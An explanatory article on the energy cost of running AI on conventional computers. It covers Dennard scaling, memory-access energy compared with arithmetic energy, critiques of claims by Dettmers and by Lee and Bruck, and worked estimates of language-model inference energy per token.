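# Energy limits of conventional computers and the pace of AI progress

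## How a conventional computer spends energy on AI

Nearly all artificial intelligence (AI) runs on conventional digital computers, which store numbers in one place and do arithmetic on them in another. Moving numbers between the two often takes more energy than the arithmetic. This is a particular problem for AI systems, because they consist of billions of stored numbers that the computer must fetch again and again. For about thirty years, shrinking transistors made each operation faster and made it use less energy. That improvement weakened in the mid-2000s, and demand for AI computation has since grown much faster than chip efficiency. People disagree about how much this slows AI progress.

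Energy is measured in joules. Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, and one watt is one joule per second. A chip that draws 1,000 watts for an hour uses 3.6 million joules, or one kilowatt-hour, the unit used on electricity bills. For AI hardware, the useful measure of efficiency is floating-point operations (FLOP) per joule. A floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. Dividing a chip's speed in FLOP per second by its power in watts gives its FLOP per joule.

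Physicists usually call a computer "classical" to contrast it with a quantum computer. Writers on AI hardware often use the word differently. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, contrasts "classical computing systems" with neuromorphic ones, which imitate the brain's neurons. In this sense, a classical, or conventional, computer is any digital machine with a separate memory and processor, which includes both a desktop PC from 1995 and the machines in a data centre full of the newest AI chips.

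### What a neural network computes

A computer stores a neural network as a very large set of numbers, called weights, in tables called matrices. It turns an input such as a sentence into lists of numbers and multiplies those lists by one matrix after another, with some less demanding steps in between. Each number in the result is an inner product, which the computer finds by multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The inner product of (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) is 4 + 10 + 18 = 32.

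A matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns holds 100 million weights. Multiplying it by one list of 10,000 numbers takes 10,000 inner products, or about 200 million FLOP. The processor uses each weight once, for one multiplication and one addition. Much of the energy problem comes from having to fetch a weight for every two operations.

The weights start out random. During training, the computer runs text through the network and compares the network's prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the actual one. It works out how much each weight contributed to the error and shifts every weight slightly. Training a language model means repeating this over trillions of tokens. According to Perkowitz (2026), in *The physics of novel computation*, the largest runs use up to 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs) and draw tens to hundreds of megawatts.

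Inference, the use of a finished model, does not change the model's weights. Producing one answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training. But the service runs day and night for a very large number of people, and Perkowitz expects inference to dominate AI's energy use in the long run.

### Memory on one side, arithmetic on the other

The split between storage and arithmetic goes back to Charles Babbage's 1837 design for a mechanical computer. In 1945, John von Neumann proposed storing a computer's instructions in the same memory as its data, so that a new task needs only a new program. The drawback is that data and instructions share one channel to the processor. Backus (1982), in *Function-level computing*, called this channel the "von Neumann bottleneck".

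John Backus, the creator of the programming language Fortran, illustrated the problem with the inner product, an operation that now makes up much of the computation in AI data centres. A conventional program computes it in a loop that fetches one entry from each of two lists, multiplies them, adds the product to a running total, and repeats for the next pair. Both lists pass through the channel one word at a time. Backus objected mainly to the effect of this on programming languages, but energy use later became the larger complaint.

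Engineers have eased the bottleneck by arranging memory in levels. Registers, the smallest and fastest, sit beside the arithmetic circuits. The next level consists of caches of SRAM (static random-access memory), which is fast but takes up a lot of room on the processor chip. Main memory sits on separate chips of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which hold far more data in the same area. AI accelerators, chips built for neural-network arithmetic, mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a form of DRAM in stacks beside the processor. The last level is the memory of other machines, connected by cable.

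Borkar and Chien (2011) explain in *The Future of Microprocessors* that DRAM is slow because manufacturers organised the chips for density, to give buyers large capacity at the lowest cost. Processors meanwhile sped up, and the wait for DRAM grew from tens of clock cycles to hundreds. Caches hide this wait when a program reuses data soon after fetching it.

The weights of a large model are far too big for any cache, so they are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *Hurdles on the road to AGI* (2026), a slide deck by the computer architect John Hennessy, lists 192 gigabytes of HBM and a bandwidth of 7,370 gigabytes per second for the seventh version of Google's accelerator, the TPU. Reading all of that memory once takes about 26 milliseconds. A model that does not fit must be split across several chips, which then have to exchange data. Memory farther from the processor also takes more energy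 to access. In Hennessy's figures, one access to off-chip DRAM takes more than a hundred times the energy of an access to the nearest cache.

### Why a switching transistor uses energy

A transistor is an electrical switch. The voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current can flow between the other two. Almost all chips today use CMOS, a transistor technology in which current ideally flows only while a circuit changes state.

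The gate and the wire leading to it store a little electric charge, as a capacitor does. Charging a capacitance $C$ to a voltage $V$ draws an energy of $CV^2$ from the supply. Half of that becomes heat on the way in. The other half stays in the capacitor until the circuit switches back to 0, and then becomes heat as well. A full cycle from 0 to 1 and back therefore costs $CV^2$, however slowly it happens. For a whole chip with total capacitance $C$ and $f$ clock cycles a second, of which an average circuit switches in a fraction $\alpha$, the dynamic power is

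$$P = \alpha\, C V^2 f$$

Power is proportional to the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage by 10 percent saves 19 percent of the power. Capacitance grows with the length of a wire, so moving data farther takes more energy, even within one chip. Borkar and Chien considered a hypothetical processor that does three trillion operations a second and moves three 64-bit numbers for each one. Moving those numbers one millimetre on average would take almost 58 watts, out of a power budget of about 65 watts for a desktop chip. Moving them a tenth of a millimetre would take about 6 watts.

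### Dennard scaling

In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974), Robert Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens to all these quantities when a transistor shrinks. They divided every dimension and voltage by the same factor, κ, and multiplied the concentration of impurity atoms in the silicon by κ. The electric field inside the transistor then stays the same, so the smaller device behaves like the larger one. They built a pair of transistors with κ = 5, shrinking the channel from 5 micrometres to 1, and the measured curves of current against voltage agreed closely once they rescaled both axes by five.

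Chip makers later took steps of about 1.4, since dividing length and width by 1.4 halves a transistor's area. Capacitance falls by 1.4, voltage squared falls by about 2, and the shorter delay lets the clock run 1.4 times faster. The power of one transistor changes by

$$\frac{1}{1.4} \times \frac{1}{1.4^2} \times 1.4 \approx \frac{1}{2}$$

When transistors shrink to half their area and their voltage is cut, each uses half the power, so power per unit area stays the same. Without the voltage cut, each transistor uses as much power as before, but twice as many fit on every square millimetre, so power per unit area doubles.

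| Change in one generation | Voltage falls by 1.4 | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Area of a transistor | ÷ 2 | ÷ 2 |
| Capacitance | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Clock frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Energy of one switching cycle | ÷ 2.7 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Power of one transistor | ÷ 2 | unchanged |
| Power per unit area | unchanged | × 2 |

The industry never followed the recipe exactly. According to *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005), manufacturers kept the supply at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, because the switch to CMOS had saved enough power to allow it. Voltage then fell with feature size down to the 130-nanometre generation, where the trend implies about 1.3 volts. Power per unit area still rose 30-fold over the period, mainly because designers roughly doubled clock frequency each generation instead of raising it by a factor of 1.4.

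### Why voltage stopped falling

After the 130-nanometre generation, supply voltage barely fell because of leakage, the small current that passes through a transistor even when it is off.

A transistor's threshold is the gate voltage at which it turns on. If the supply voltage falls and the threshold does not, the transistor switches more slowly, so designers want to lower both together. But leakage grows exponentially as the threshold drops. In one example from Horowitz and colleagues, lowering the threshold by about 160 millivolts increases leakage a hundredfold. This happens because some electrons always have enough thermal energy to get past the barrier, and their number depends on temperature, which does not change when the transistor shrinks.

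Dennard and colleagues had noted that behaviour below the threshold "does not scale as desired", and that correcting it would mean dividing the absolute temperature by κ as well. For κ = 5 that is about 60 kelvin, which would have upset the rest of the scaling by making electrons move more easily. The problem hardly mattered in 1974, because a typical threshold was about 2 volts. By 2005, Horowitz and colleagues calculated that the best threshold for a 90-nanometre circuit running at 1 volt was under 0.2 volts. Lowering it further would have wasted more energy in leakage than it saved in switching.

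Once voltage stopped falling, faster clocks made chips hotter. Even at the same clock speed, shrinking transistors by the full amount would have raised power per unit area by a factor of 1.4 each generation. Designers therefore stopped raising clock speeds, and Perkowitz notes that frequencies have stayed at about 3 to 5 gigahertz since.

### Many cores, then accelerators

As transistors shrank, designers used the extra ones to do more things at once. Two processing units running at half speed can match one at full speed, and the pair uses less energy because slower circuits work at a lower voltage. Dividing the same number of transistors among smaller cores can also raise total throughput, because a core's performance grows only as the square root of its transistor count, according to a rule of thumb called Pollack's rule. Borkar and Chien used the rule to calculate that, with 150 million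 transistors, six large cores give six times the throughput of one large core, while thirty cores a fifth of that size give about 13 times.

All this helps only when the work splits into independent pieces. Much ordinary software is hard to split this way, but matrix multiplication splits almost perfectly because no inner product depends on another. So GPUs, which have hundreds to thousands of simple cores for drawing images, turned out to suit neural networks well.

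Specialisation also saves energy, because a general-purpose processor does much of its work just to determine what to do next. In Hennessy's breakdown, control circuits take up 30 percent of an Intel Skylake core and arithmetic circuits 21 percent, while in Google's second TPU control takes up 2 percent and arithmetic 39 percent. Borkar and Chien estimate that circuits hardwired for one kind of task could improve energy efficiency 50 to 500 times.

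AI accelerators have improved faster at arithmetic than at fetching the numbers they work on. Del Sozzo and Fleming (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that from the mid-2000s through 2025 the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of their off-chip memory doubled about every 3.3 years. Engineers call this widening gap the memory wall.

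### Moore's law and the law on power

People often confuse Moore's law with Dennard scaling because, for decades, shrinking transistors delivered both. Moore's law concerns the number of transistors on a chip, not heat. Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore forecast that this number would double roughly every two years. The equivalent for energy is Koomey's law, under which computations per joule doubled about every 1.57 years. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* traces this trend from about 100 joules per operation in the 1940s to picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in recent accelerators, and describes the curve as flattening.

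The plans of TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of most leading AI chips, show how quickly chip density and power use are now improving. Its N2 process entered volume production in 2025, and its successor, A14, is due in 2028. TSMC plans for A14 to fit just over 20 percent more logic into the same area as N2 and use up to 30 percent less power at the same speed. At 20 percent every three years, density would take about eleven years to double. The earlier step from TSMC's N16 process to N7 tripled it. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) lists a separate process for AI chips, A16, due to enter volume production in 2027, with 7 to 10 percent more density than the N2P version of N2 and 15 to 20 percent less power.

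Improvements in energy efficiency have slowed less than improvements in density. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC claims 4.2X efficiency gain over a decade from N7 to A14* reports a company slide claiming a 4.2-fold gain from 2018 to 2028, or about 15 percent a year. Five full generations of Dennard scaling would have brought a gain of roughly 150-fold. Still, the power saved in each new process generation now exceeds the gain in density, so heat per unit area at a given clock speed should fall slightly from N2 to A14, after rising by about a third from N16 to N7.

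The energy efficiency of AI hardware has improved faster than that of its transistors. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *AI energy use* that this efficiency rises by roughly 40 percent a year, so much of the gain must come from the design of chips and systems. Hennessy doubts that this improvement can continue as before and describes the easy gains from specialised chips as "largely harvested".

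Demand for computation is growing faster than efficiency. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train frontier language models is growing fivefold a year. Efficiency gains cover only a small part of that growth, so the rest has to come from more chips, longer training runs and more electricity. As of 2025, the power needed to train a leading model was doubling every year.

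The growth in AI's energy use does not come from chips alone. A payroll program does the same job on each new computer and uses less energy every time, whereas AI developers keep making the job larger. This raises the questions of why AI's energy use grows with the amount of training data and the range of tasks, and whether that growth slows AI progress. It does not necessarily do so, because developers can buy more power or find methods that reach the same result with less computation.

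## The energy cost of one multiplication and one memory read

Multiplying two 32-bit numbers took about 3.7 picojoules (pJ) on a 45-nanometre chip, and fetching one 32-bit number from main memory took about 640 pJ. Both figures come from *Computing's energy problem*, a 2014 conference talk by the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz. Arithmetic now takes much less energy and AI chips use a different kind of memory, but people still quote his figures as if they described current hardware. For example, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives his memory figure for "modern process technologies".

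### Horowitz's figures

Hennessy reproduces much of the table in *Hurdles on the road to AGI*:

| Operation on a 45-nanometre chip | Energy (pJ) |
|---|---|
| 8-bit integer addition | 0.03 |
| 32-bit integer addition | 0.1 |
| 16-bit floating-point multiplication | 1.1 |
| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 3.7 |
| Register access | 6 |
| Nearest cache (L1) | 10 |
| Second cache (L2) | 20 |
| Third cache (L3) | 100 |
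| Control circuits, per instruction | 20–40 |
| Off-chip DRAM | 1,300–2,600 |

The cache and DRAM rows are for 64 bits. A DRAM access takes more than 40,000 times as much energy as an 8-bit addition, but it also delivers eight times as many bits as each number being added. In slides by the MIT engineer Vivienne Sze, which use 32 bits throughout, a DRAM access takes about 170 times as much energy as a multiplication. Vahdatpour and Zhang (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Software–Hardware Co-Design for Machine Learning*, use the round figure of 200.

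The gap is smaller on an ordinary processor, because every instruction also uses energy for control and registers. A multiplication with this overhead uses roughly 40 pJ, so a 32-bit memory read uses only about 16 times as much. Accelerators remove most of the overhead, so memory becomes the main use of energy.

### Where the energy of a memory read goes

A DRAM cell stores one bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. To read it, the memory controller first opens a whole row of cells. Each cell in the row connects to a long wire, and an amplifier at the end of the wire detects the small change in voltage. A second command selects part of the row and sends those bits to the processor. In HBM, they travel across the memory chip, down through the stack and over to the accelerator next to it.

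Most of the energy goes into moving the data. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a new inference chip, uses a reported figure of 3.44 pJ per bit for HBM3E, the generation before the current HBM4. In its energy model, opening the row takes 0.18 pJ per bit and the interface to the processor takes 0.25 pJ. That leaves about 3 pJ for the wires inside the stack, which use 0.2 pJ for each millimetre a bit travels across a chip and 0.148 pJ for each layer it passes through. On a panel with Kim, Bhoja and Keeton (2026), Ralph Wittig of the chip designer AMD likewise attributed as much as 90 percent of HBM power to moving data.

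*Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at ETH Zurich that measured the power drawn by 36 stacks of HBM2, an older generation of this memory, during reads of different patterns of ones and zeros. Power was 29 percent higher when every signal on one set of internal wires flipped with each transfer than when those signals stayed constant, because a wire that keeps its voltage doesn't need recharging.

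### Energy per bit of each kind of memory

Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, list the power and bandwidth of five kinds of memory. Dividing power by bandwidth gives energy per bit. An HBM4 stack draws 40 watts and delivers 1,638 gigabytes a second:

$$\frac{40\ \text{J/s}}{1{,}638 \times 10^9 \times 8\ \text{bits/s}} \approx 3.05 \times 10^{-12}\ \text{J per bit}$$

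The same division for the other types gives:

| Memory | Power (watts) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Energy per bit (pJ) | Energy for a 16-bit weight (pJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 stack | 40 | 1,638 | 3.1 | 49 |
| High-bandwidth flash stack | under 80 | 1,638 | under 6.1 | under 98 |
| LPDDR5 module | 3 | 51 | 7.4 | 118 |
| DDR5 module | 12 | 51 | 29 | 470 |
| Flash card | 50 | 4 | 1,600 | 25,000 |

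DDR5 is standard server memory, and LPDDR5 is a related low-power type. High-bandwidth flash is a proposed stack of flash chips that would hold about ten times as much data as HBM but would wear out if rewritten often.

Ma and Patterson call their numbers a ballpark comparison, and measured HBM uses more energy per bit than those numbers suggest. Olgun and colleagues ran a memory-reading program on three of Nvidia's H200 accelerators, which use HBM3E. The memory drew 248 watts, roughly 35 percent of the accelerator's power budget, while delivering 4.52 terabytes a second. That is about 6.9 pJ per bit. The figure may be higher partly because they designed the program to draw a lot of power and included the power the memory uses even when idle.

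No public measurements of HBM4 were available, so the estimate of 6.2 to 6.7 pJ per bit comes from a model. In that model, with both generations at full speed and HBM4 at the highest voltages considered, HBM4 uses almost exactly as much energy per bit as the previous generation. Lower voltages save up to 6 percent. A range of 3 to 7 pJ per bit therefore covers current HBM, and the newest generation has improved bandwidth far more than energy per bit.

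### How the ratio has changed

Engineers at Google updated Horowitz's table for a 7-nanometre chip in 2021. Lee and Bruck (2026) quote the results in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*. The energy needed for a 32-bit multiplication fell from 3.7 to 1.31 pJ, while a 64-bit read from ordinary DRAM still took 1,300 pJ. The same read from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) took 250 to 450 pJ.

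For 16-bit arithmetic, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) gives about 0.15 pJ per operation. The lowest figure comes from a 5-nanometre test chip that Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, described in a 2023 talk. It performed 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, or about 0.0105 pJ each, including the energy of its small on-chip memories. The last two rows below combine these figures with an HBM energy of 3 to 7 pJ per bit.

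| Arithmetic and memory | One operation (pJ) | Fetching one number (pJ) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, 45 nm, ordinary DRAM | 3.7 | 640 | 170 |
| 32-bit, 7 nm, ordinary DRAM | 1.31 | 650 | 500 |
| 32-bit, 7 nm, HBM | 1.31 | 125–225 | 95–170 |
| 16-bit, 2023 estimate, HBM | 0.15 | 48–112 | 320–750 |
| 4-bit, 5 nm test chip, HBM | 0.0105 | 12–28 | 1,100–2,700 |

With ordinary DRAM, the ratio of memory-read energy to multiplication energy nearly tripled between 45 and 7 nanometres. Switching to HBM brought it back to Horowitz's level or below. Smaller number formats then raised it again, because halving the number of bits halves the energy needed to fetch a number but cuts the energy needed to multiply it by more than half. In Horowitz's table, a 32-bit multiplication uses 3.4 times as much energy as a 16-bit one.

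Between the first row and the last, the energy needed to fetch a number fell by a factor of 23 to 53, but the ratio rose because the energy needed for an operation fell by a factor of about 350. The last row is a best case, since the test chip reached its top efficiency at 0.46 volts, where circuits run slowly. But numbers this small are usable. *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware* (Dally, 2023) reports that a language model running on 4-bit numbers lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on a reading test, provided that each group of 64 numbers had its own scale factor.

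### Why shrinking transistors helps arithmetic more than wires

A wire and a neighbouring conductor form a capacitor. In the simplest approximation, which a University of Pennsylvania lecture uses, its capacitance is

$$C = \frac{\varepsilon W L}{s}$$

where $W$ is the width of the wire, $L$ its length, $s$ the gap to the neighbour and $\varepsilon$ a property of the insulator between them. As with a transistor's gate, each change of voltage turns $\frac{1}{2}CV^2$ into heat, so the energy is proportional to the length. The lecture's example wire has 0.17 picofarads per millimetre, which at 1 volt gives 0.085 pJ for each change. Dally's rule of thumb is 0.1 pJ per bit per millimetre.

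A new manufacturing process makes wires narrower and puts them closer together. If $W$ and $s$ shrink by the same factor, the capacitance of each millimetre stays the same, so the energy per millimetre can fall only if the voltage does, and voltage has fallen little since the mid-2000s. A multiplier still uses less energy because its transistors and the wires between them get smaller, but a wire across the whole chip stays the same length because designers fill the same area with more circuits instead of making the chip smaller.

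Google's figures fit this explanation. As *Exstill* (2026) summarises them, the energy of arithmetic fell by a factor of 2.1 to 4.3 between 45 and 7 nanometres, while the energy of reading a small block of SRAM fell by a factor of 1.3 to 2.4 and that of driving a given length of wire by less than a factor of 2. SRAM is also shrinking more slowly than it used to. A square millimetre of SRAM at 7 nanometres held about a fifth as much data as ideal scaling from 65 nanometres would have allowed, and the engineers estimated that the step to 5 nanometres would increase this by only 13 percent. A cache of a given capacity therefore stays physically large, and its wires stay long.

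By Dally's figures, adding two numbers takes about as much energy as moving them 10 micrometres. A 48-millimetre round trip across a large GPU takes 4.8 pJ per bit, about the same as his figure for an entire DRAM access.

### Does the cost grow with the square of distance?

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, uses the resources needed to move data to argue that hardware progress is almost over. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he writes that "movement scales quadratically with distance to local computation units". He gives the example of a processor's caches. They all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because they are farther away.

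Dettmers does not say whether "movement" means energy, delay or the amount of data, but the claim is wrong for energy. Dally gives 5 pJ for reading a word from an SRAM of kilobytes and 50 pJ for reading one from an SRAM of megabytes. A memory with a thousand times the capacity has roughly a thousand times the area, so it is about 32 times as wide. If energy grew with the square of that distance, reading the larger memory would take a thousand times as much energy, but it takes ten times as much. *TPU v4* (2023), by the engineers behind Google's fourth TPU, uses a similar rule, in which power grows with the square root of a memory's capacity, and so in proportion to its width.

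The delay on a bare wire grows with the square of its length, because resistance and capacitance both increase with length and the time to charge the wire depends on their product. Designers therefore place amplifiers at regular intervals, which makes the delay grow in proportion to length. The amplifiers use energy too, but the number needed is proportional to the wire's length, so energy also stays proportional to length.

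Traffic, the number of bits a program moves, depends on the algorithm and on how much data fits near the processor. It can grow with the square of a quantity such as the length of a text, but this growth is unrelated to the length of a wire. Dettmers also refers to "the squared nature of memory access patterns", so he may partly have meant traffic.

The energy also depends on factors other than distance. *CLIPGen* (2026) modelled a 30-millimetre link between two chips at about 0.77 pJ per bit, a quarter of what Dally's rule gives for the same distance on a single chip. Versions of the link with a higher supply voltage needed 1.2 to 1.4 pJ per bit.

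Dettmers's weaker claim, that memory access uses more energy relative to computation as transistors shrink, agrees with Google's figures. Putting memory ten times closer cuts wire energy by up to a factor of ten if that energy grows linearly with distance, and by up to a factor of a hundred if it grows with the square of distance. Long wires are therefore less of an obstacle than Dettmers suggests, and shortening them saves less energy.

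### Using each number many times

A computer does not have to fetch a number again for every operation. If it fetches a number once and uses it in $k$ operations, the energy per operation is

$$E = E_{\text{op}} + \frac{E_{\text{fetch}}}{k}$$

Take a 16-bit weight from HBM at 5 pJ per bit, which costs 80 pJ, and operations at 0.15 pJ each. Multiplying a matrix by a single list of numbers uses each weight for only two operations, so $k = 2$. Each operation then costs about 40 pJ, and arithmetic accounts for only 0.4 percent of that. Multiplying the same matrix by 1,000 lists at once raises $k$ to 2,000. The fetch now adds 0.04 pJ per operation, and arithmetic makes up about four fifths of the total. (This leaves out the cost of moving data around on the chip.)

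Engineers measure reuse as arithmetic intensity, the number of operations performed for each byte fetched from memory. With these figures, fetching and arithmetic use equal energy at about 270 operations per byte.

Reuse also saves energy within the chip. Google's TPU v4 arranges its multipliers in grids of 128 by 128, and each input feeds 128 of them before the chip has to read it from SRAM again. On Nvidia's A100, each input feeds four. The A100 drew 30 to 90 percent more power in Google's comparison, and Google's engineers suggest the lower reuse as one possible reason, along with the GPU's much larger register file and longer wires. They tested the value of a large on-chip memory more directly by switching on an extra 128 megabytes of SRAM in the TPU, which raised its performance per watt by 24 percent.

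The energy overhead of an instruction also matters less when the instruction does more arithmetic. Dally puts the overhead of fetching and decoding an instruction and fetching its inputs at 30 pJ on a 45-nanometre chip. That is twenty times the energy of a single 16-bit multiply-and-add, but about a quarter of the 110 pJ used for arithmetic in an instruction that multiplies small matrices.

*Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System* (2016) argued that efficient computers must leave their DRAM idle almost all the time. Memory already used more than half of system power, so even perfectly efficient arithmetic would have cut the total by less than half. Programs can leave DRAM idle only by reusing data held in cache, and some calculations allow little reuse. Adding up a long table uses each entry once, however good the cache is. A language model writing an answer for one user reuses almost as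 little, because it needs all its active weights again for every token.

### Lee's disjunction constant

Wonsuk Lee and Jehoshua Bruck turn the gap between transport and arithmetic into a warning about AI. Their "operation-operand disjunction constant" is

$$G_d = \frac{E_{\text{move}}(1\ \text{bit},\ 1\ \text{metre})}{E_{\text{compute}}(1\ \text{operation})}$$

They give the energy for moving $N$ bits over a distance $d$ as $\alpha N d^{\beta}$, where $\alpha$ depends on the technology and $\beta$ lies between 1 and 3. They write that as $G_d$ rises, data movement "threatens to stall progress" and may cap the growth of AI. Their advice to bring computation and memory together would suit a memory company such as SK Hynix, which makes HBM and employs Lee. They also thank the chairman of SK Inc. for "inspiration and support".

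The paper does not use its definition of $G_d$ consistently. With Dally's 0.1 pJ per millimetre and a 1.31 pJ multiplication, the formula gives a $G_d$ of about 76. Lee and Bruck report 992 for current main memory because they divide the energy of a whole 64-bit DRAM access by that of one 32-bit multiplication. In their main proof, $G_d$ has a third meaning, a program's total transport energy divided by its total arithmetic energy.

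That proof says that placing computation next to its data cuts energy by a factor of at least $G_d^{(\beta-1)/2}$. For a $G_d$ of 1,000 and $\beta = 2$, this is about 32, which Lee and Bruck say matches the gains of chips that compute inside memory. But 32 is only a lower bound. The exact expression in the same proof is

$$\frac{1 + G_d}{1 + G_d\,(d_{\min}/d)^{\beta}}$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the shortest possible distance. With their own estimate that $d$ is 10,000 times $d_{\min}$, the saving comes to about 1,000. No such chip has come close. The paper itself cites tests of one commercial product that saved 11 to 20 percent of the energy on some database tasks and used 58 percent more on others.

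The larger problem for the warning about AI is that programs can reuse the numbers they fetch. Dividing the energy of one memory access by the energy of one operation treats every operation as if it needed its own fetch. If $G_d$ is 1,000 and each fetched number is used in 1,000 operations, transport and arithmetic use the same energy. Lee and Bruck extrapolate that $G_d$ may reach 3,000 by 2030, but by their own figures HBM lowers it to between about 190 and 340. If $G_d$ rises because arithmetic takes less energy, no calculation will need more energy than before, but programs with little reuse will stop becoming more efficient unless memory improves too.

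## A language model writing an answer

A language model answers a prompt in two phases, called prefill and decode. During prefill, the computer already has the whole prompt, so it can multiply each matrix by the number lists of thousands of tokens at once. This takes one pass through the weights, or a few if the prompt is long. During decode, the computer produces one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again to get the next, because each token depends on all those before it. A 500-token answer therefore takes about 500 passes.

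*AgentStop* (2026) includes a power trace from an Apple laptop running a coding agent. The graphics processor's power spikes during prefill and runs lower but for longer during decode. Ma and Patterson point out that prefill resembles training, while decode is very different. They wrote in 2026 that no company had yet designed a GPU or TPU solely for language-model inference, so decode runs on chips that are poorly suited to it.

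### The KV cache

Each layer of the network takes account of earlier text by computing three short lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. The inner product of the newest token's query with an earlier token's key gives a relevance score. The layer then averages the values of all earlier tokens, giving more weight to those with higher scores. Each layer runs several copies of this process, called heads, in parallel.

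The keys and values of earlier tokens never change, so the computer stores them instead of computing them again at every step. This store is the KV cache (for "key-value"). It saves a great deal of arithmetic, but the computer has to reread it for every new token, and it grows as the text gets longer:

$$\text{bytes per token of text} = 2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{width} \times \text{bytes per entry}$$

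The 2 is there because each head stores both a key and a value.

### A worked example

Take an illustrative model with 70 billion weights of one byte each, and HBM that uses 3 pJ per bit, the low end of the range for current chips. Reading all the weights once costs

$$70 \times 10^9 \times 8 \times 3 \times 10^{-12} \approx 1.7\ \text{joules}$$

If one person is using the model, every token of the answer takes that much energy. If 100 people are using it, the computer can read each matrix once and multiply it by 100 lists, one for each person's next token. This is called batching, and it cuts the energy used to read the weights to 0.017 joules per token.

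If the model has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads of width 128, and one-byte cache entries, each token of text adds 163,840 bytes to the cache. A 100,000-token context, about the length of a novel, then takes up 16 gigabytes. Rereading this cache uses about 0.4 joules for every new token. Batching doesn't reduce this energy, because each user's text has its own cache.

The arithmetic uses less energy. Each token needs two operations per weight, or 140 billion in total, which use 0.021 joules at 0.15 pJ each. Comparing the new token with 100,000 earlier ones adds 0.039 joules if each layer has 64 query heads.

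| Joules per output token | One user, 1,000-token context | 100 users, 1,000-token contexts | 100 users, 100,000-token contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | 1.7 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Reading the KV cache | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.39 |
| Arithmetic | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.060 |
| Total | 1.7 | 0.042 | 0.47 |

With 100 users, a token at the end of a long text takes eleven times as much energy as one near the start. The real difference can be larger, because the caches also take up memory. A chip with 192 gigabytes of memory, such as Google's seventh-generation TPU, can hold the weights and only seven of these 16-gigabyte caches. With only seven users, each one's share of the energy used to read the weights rises from 0.017 to 0.24 joules per token.

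The total energy used to read the cache grows with the square of the answer's length, because the cache gets longer with each token. Starting from an empty context, these reads take about 200 joules for a 10,000-token answer and about 20,000 joules for a 100,000-token answer.

Reading a prompt takes much less energy than writing the same amount of text. In this example, prefill for a 100,000-token prompt takes about 4,100 joules, nearly all of it for arithmetic. That is 0.04 joules per token, less than a tenth of the energy needed to write a token at the end of the same text.

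### When memory sets the speed

Memory bandwidth limits the speed of a calculation if its arithmetic intensity (operations per byte fetched) is low. Engineers describe this with the roofline model:

$$\text{speed} = \min(\text{peak arithmetic rate},\ \text{bandwidth} \times \text{arithmetic intensity})$$

On a graph of speed against intensity, the line rises until it reaches the chip's peak rate and then stays flat. The corner is the balance point. At lower intensities, memory supplies data too slowly to keep the arithmetic circuits busy, and at higher intensities, it can supply data faster than the circuits can use it.

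An accelerator that can do 4,000 trillion operations a second and read 8 terabytes a second has a balance point of 500 operations per byte. In the worked example, each one-byte weight takes part in two operations per user, so multiplying by the weights reaches the balance point at 250 users. With one user, the chip runs at 0.4 percent of its peak rate. It needs almost 9 milliseconds to read the weights for each token, so it can't write more than about 114 tokens a second, however fast its arithmetic is.

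Eight query heads share each key and value stored in the cache, which gives 16 operations per byte for any number of users. The part of the calculation that uses the cache therefore stays at about 3 percent of the peak rate.

Arithmetic and memory reads use equal energy at about 270 operations per byte if HBM uses 5 pJ per bit, and at 160 with the 3 pJ assumed here, which corresponds to 80 users. Between 80 and 250 users, arithmetic uses more energy than reading the weights, but memory still limits the speed. *Pagoda* (Prashanthi, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025) found the same combination in smaller neural networks on an Nvidia Jetson, a hand-sized computer. The Jetson's default setting, which runs everything at full speed, was not its most efficient one. Choosing clock speeds to suit each network cut energy use by up to 15 percent with little loss of speed.

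### How far real machines are from the example

Real machines use much more energy per token than estimated above. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.151 joules of GPU energy per token for a 32-billion-weight model handling up to 512 conversations at once on an Nvidia B200. The worked example's method gives only 0.013 joules for that model's weights and arithmetic. Cache reads, prefill, data movement within the chip and leakage presumably account for most of the rest. The example is therefore more useful for showing how energy use grows than for predicting how much a real machine will use.

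The gap is also large when a machine serves one user at a time, because a GPU draws power while it waits for memory. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, ran a 27-billion-weight model on a server with two Nvidia GPUs. When the model solved one maths problem at a time, the GPUs used about 17.5 joules per token and the whole server used nearly 30. When it handled 16 new chat requests a second, with about 20 in progress at once, the whole server used 0.92 joules per token, about a thirtieth as much, although the two tests used different prompts.

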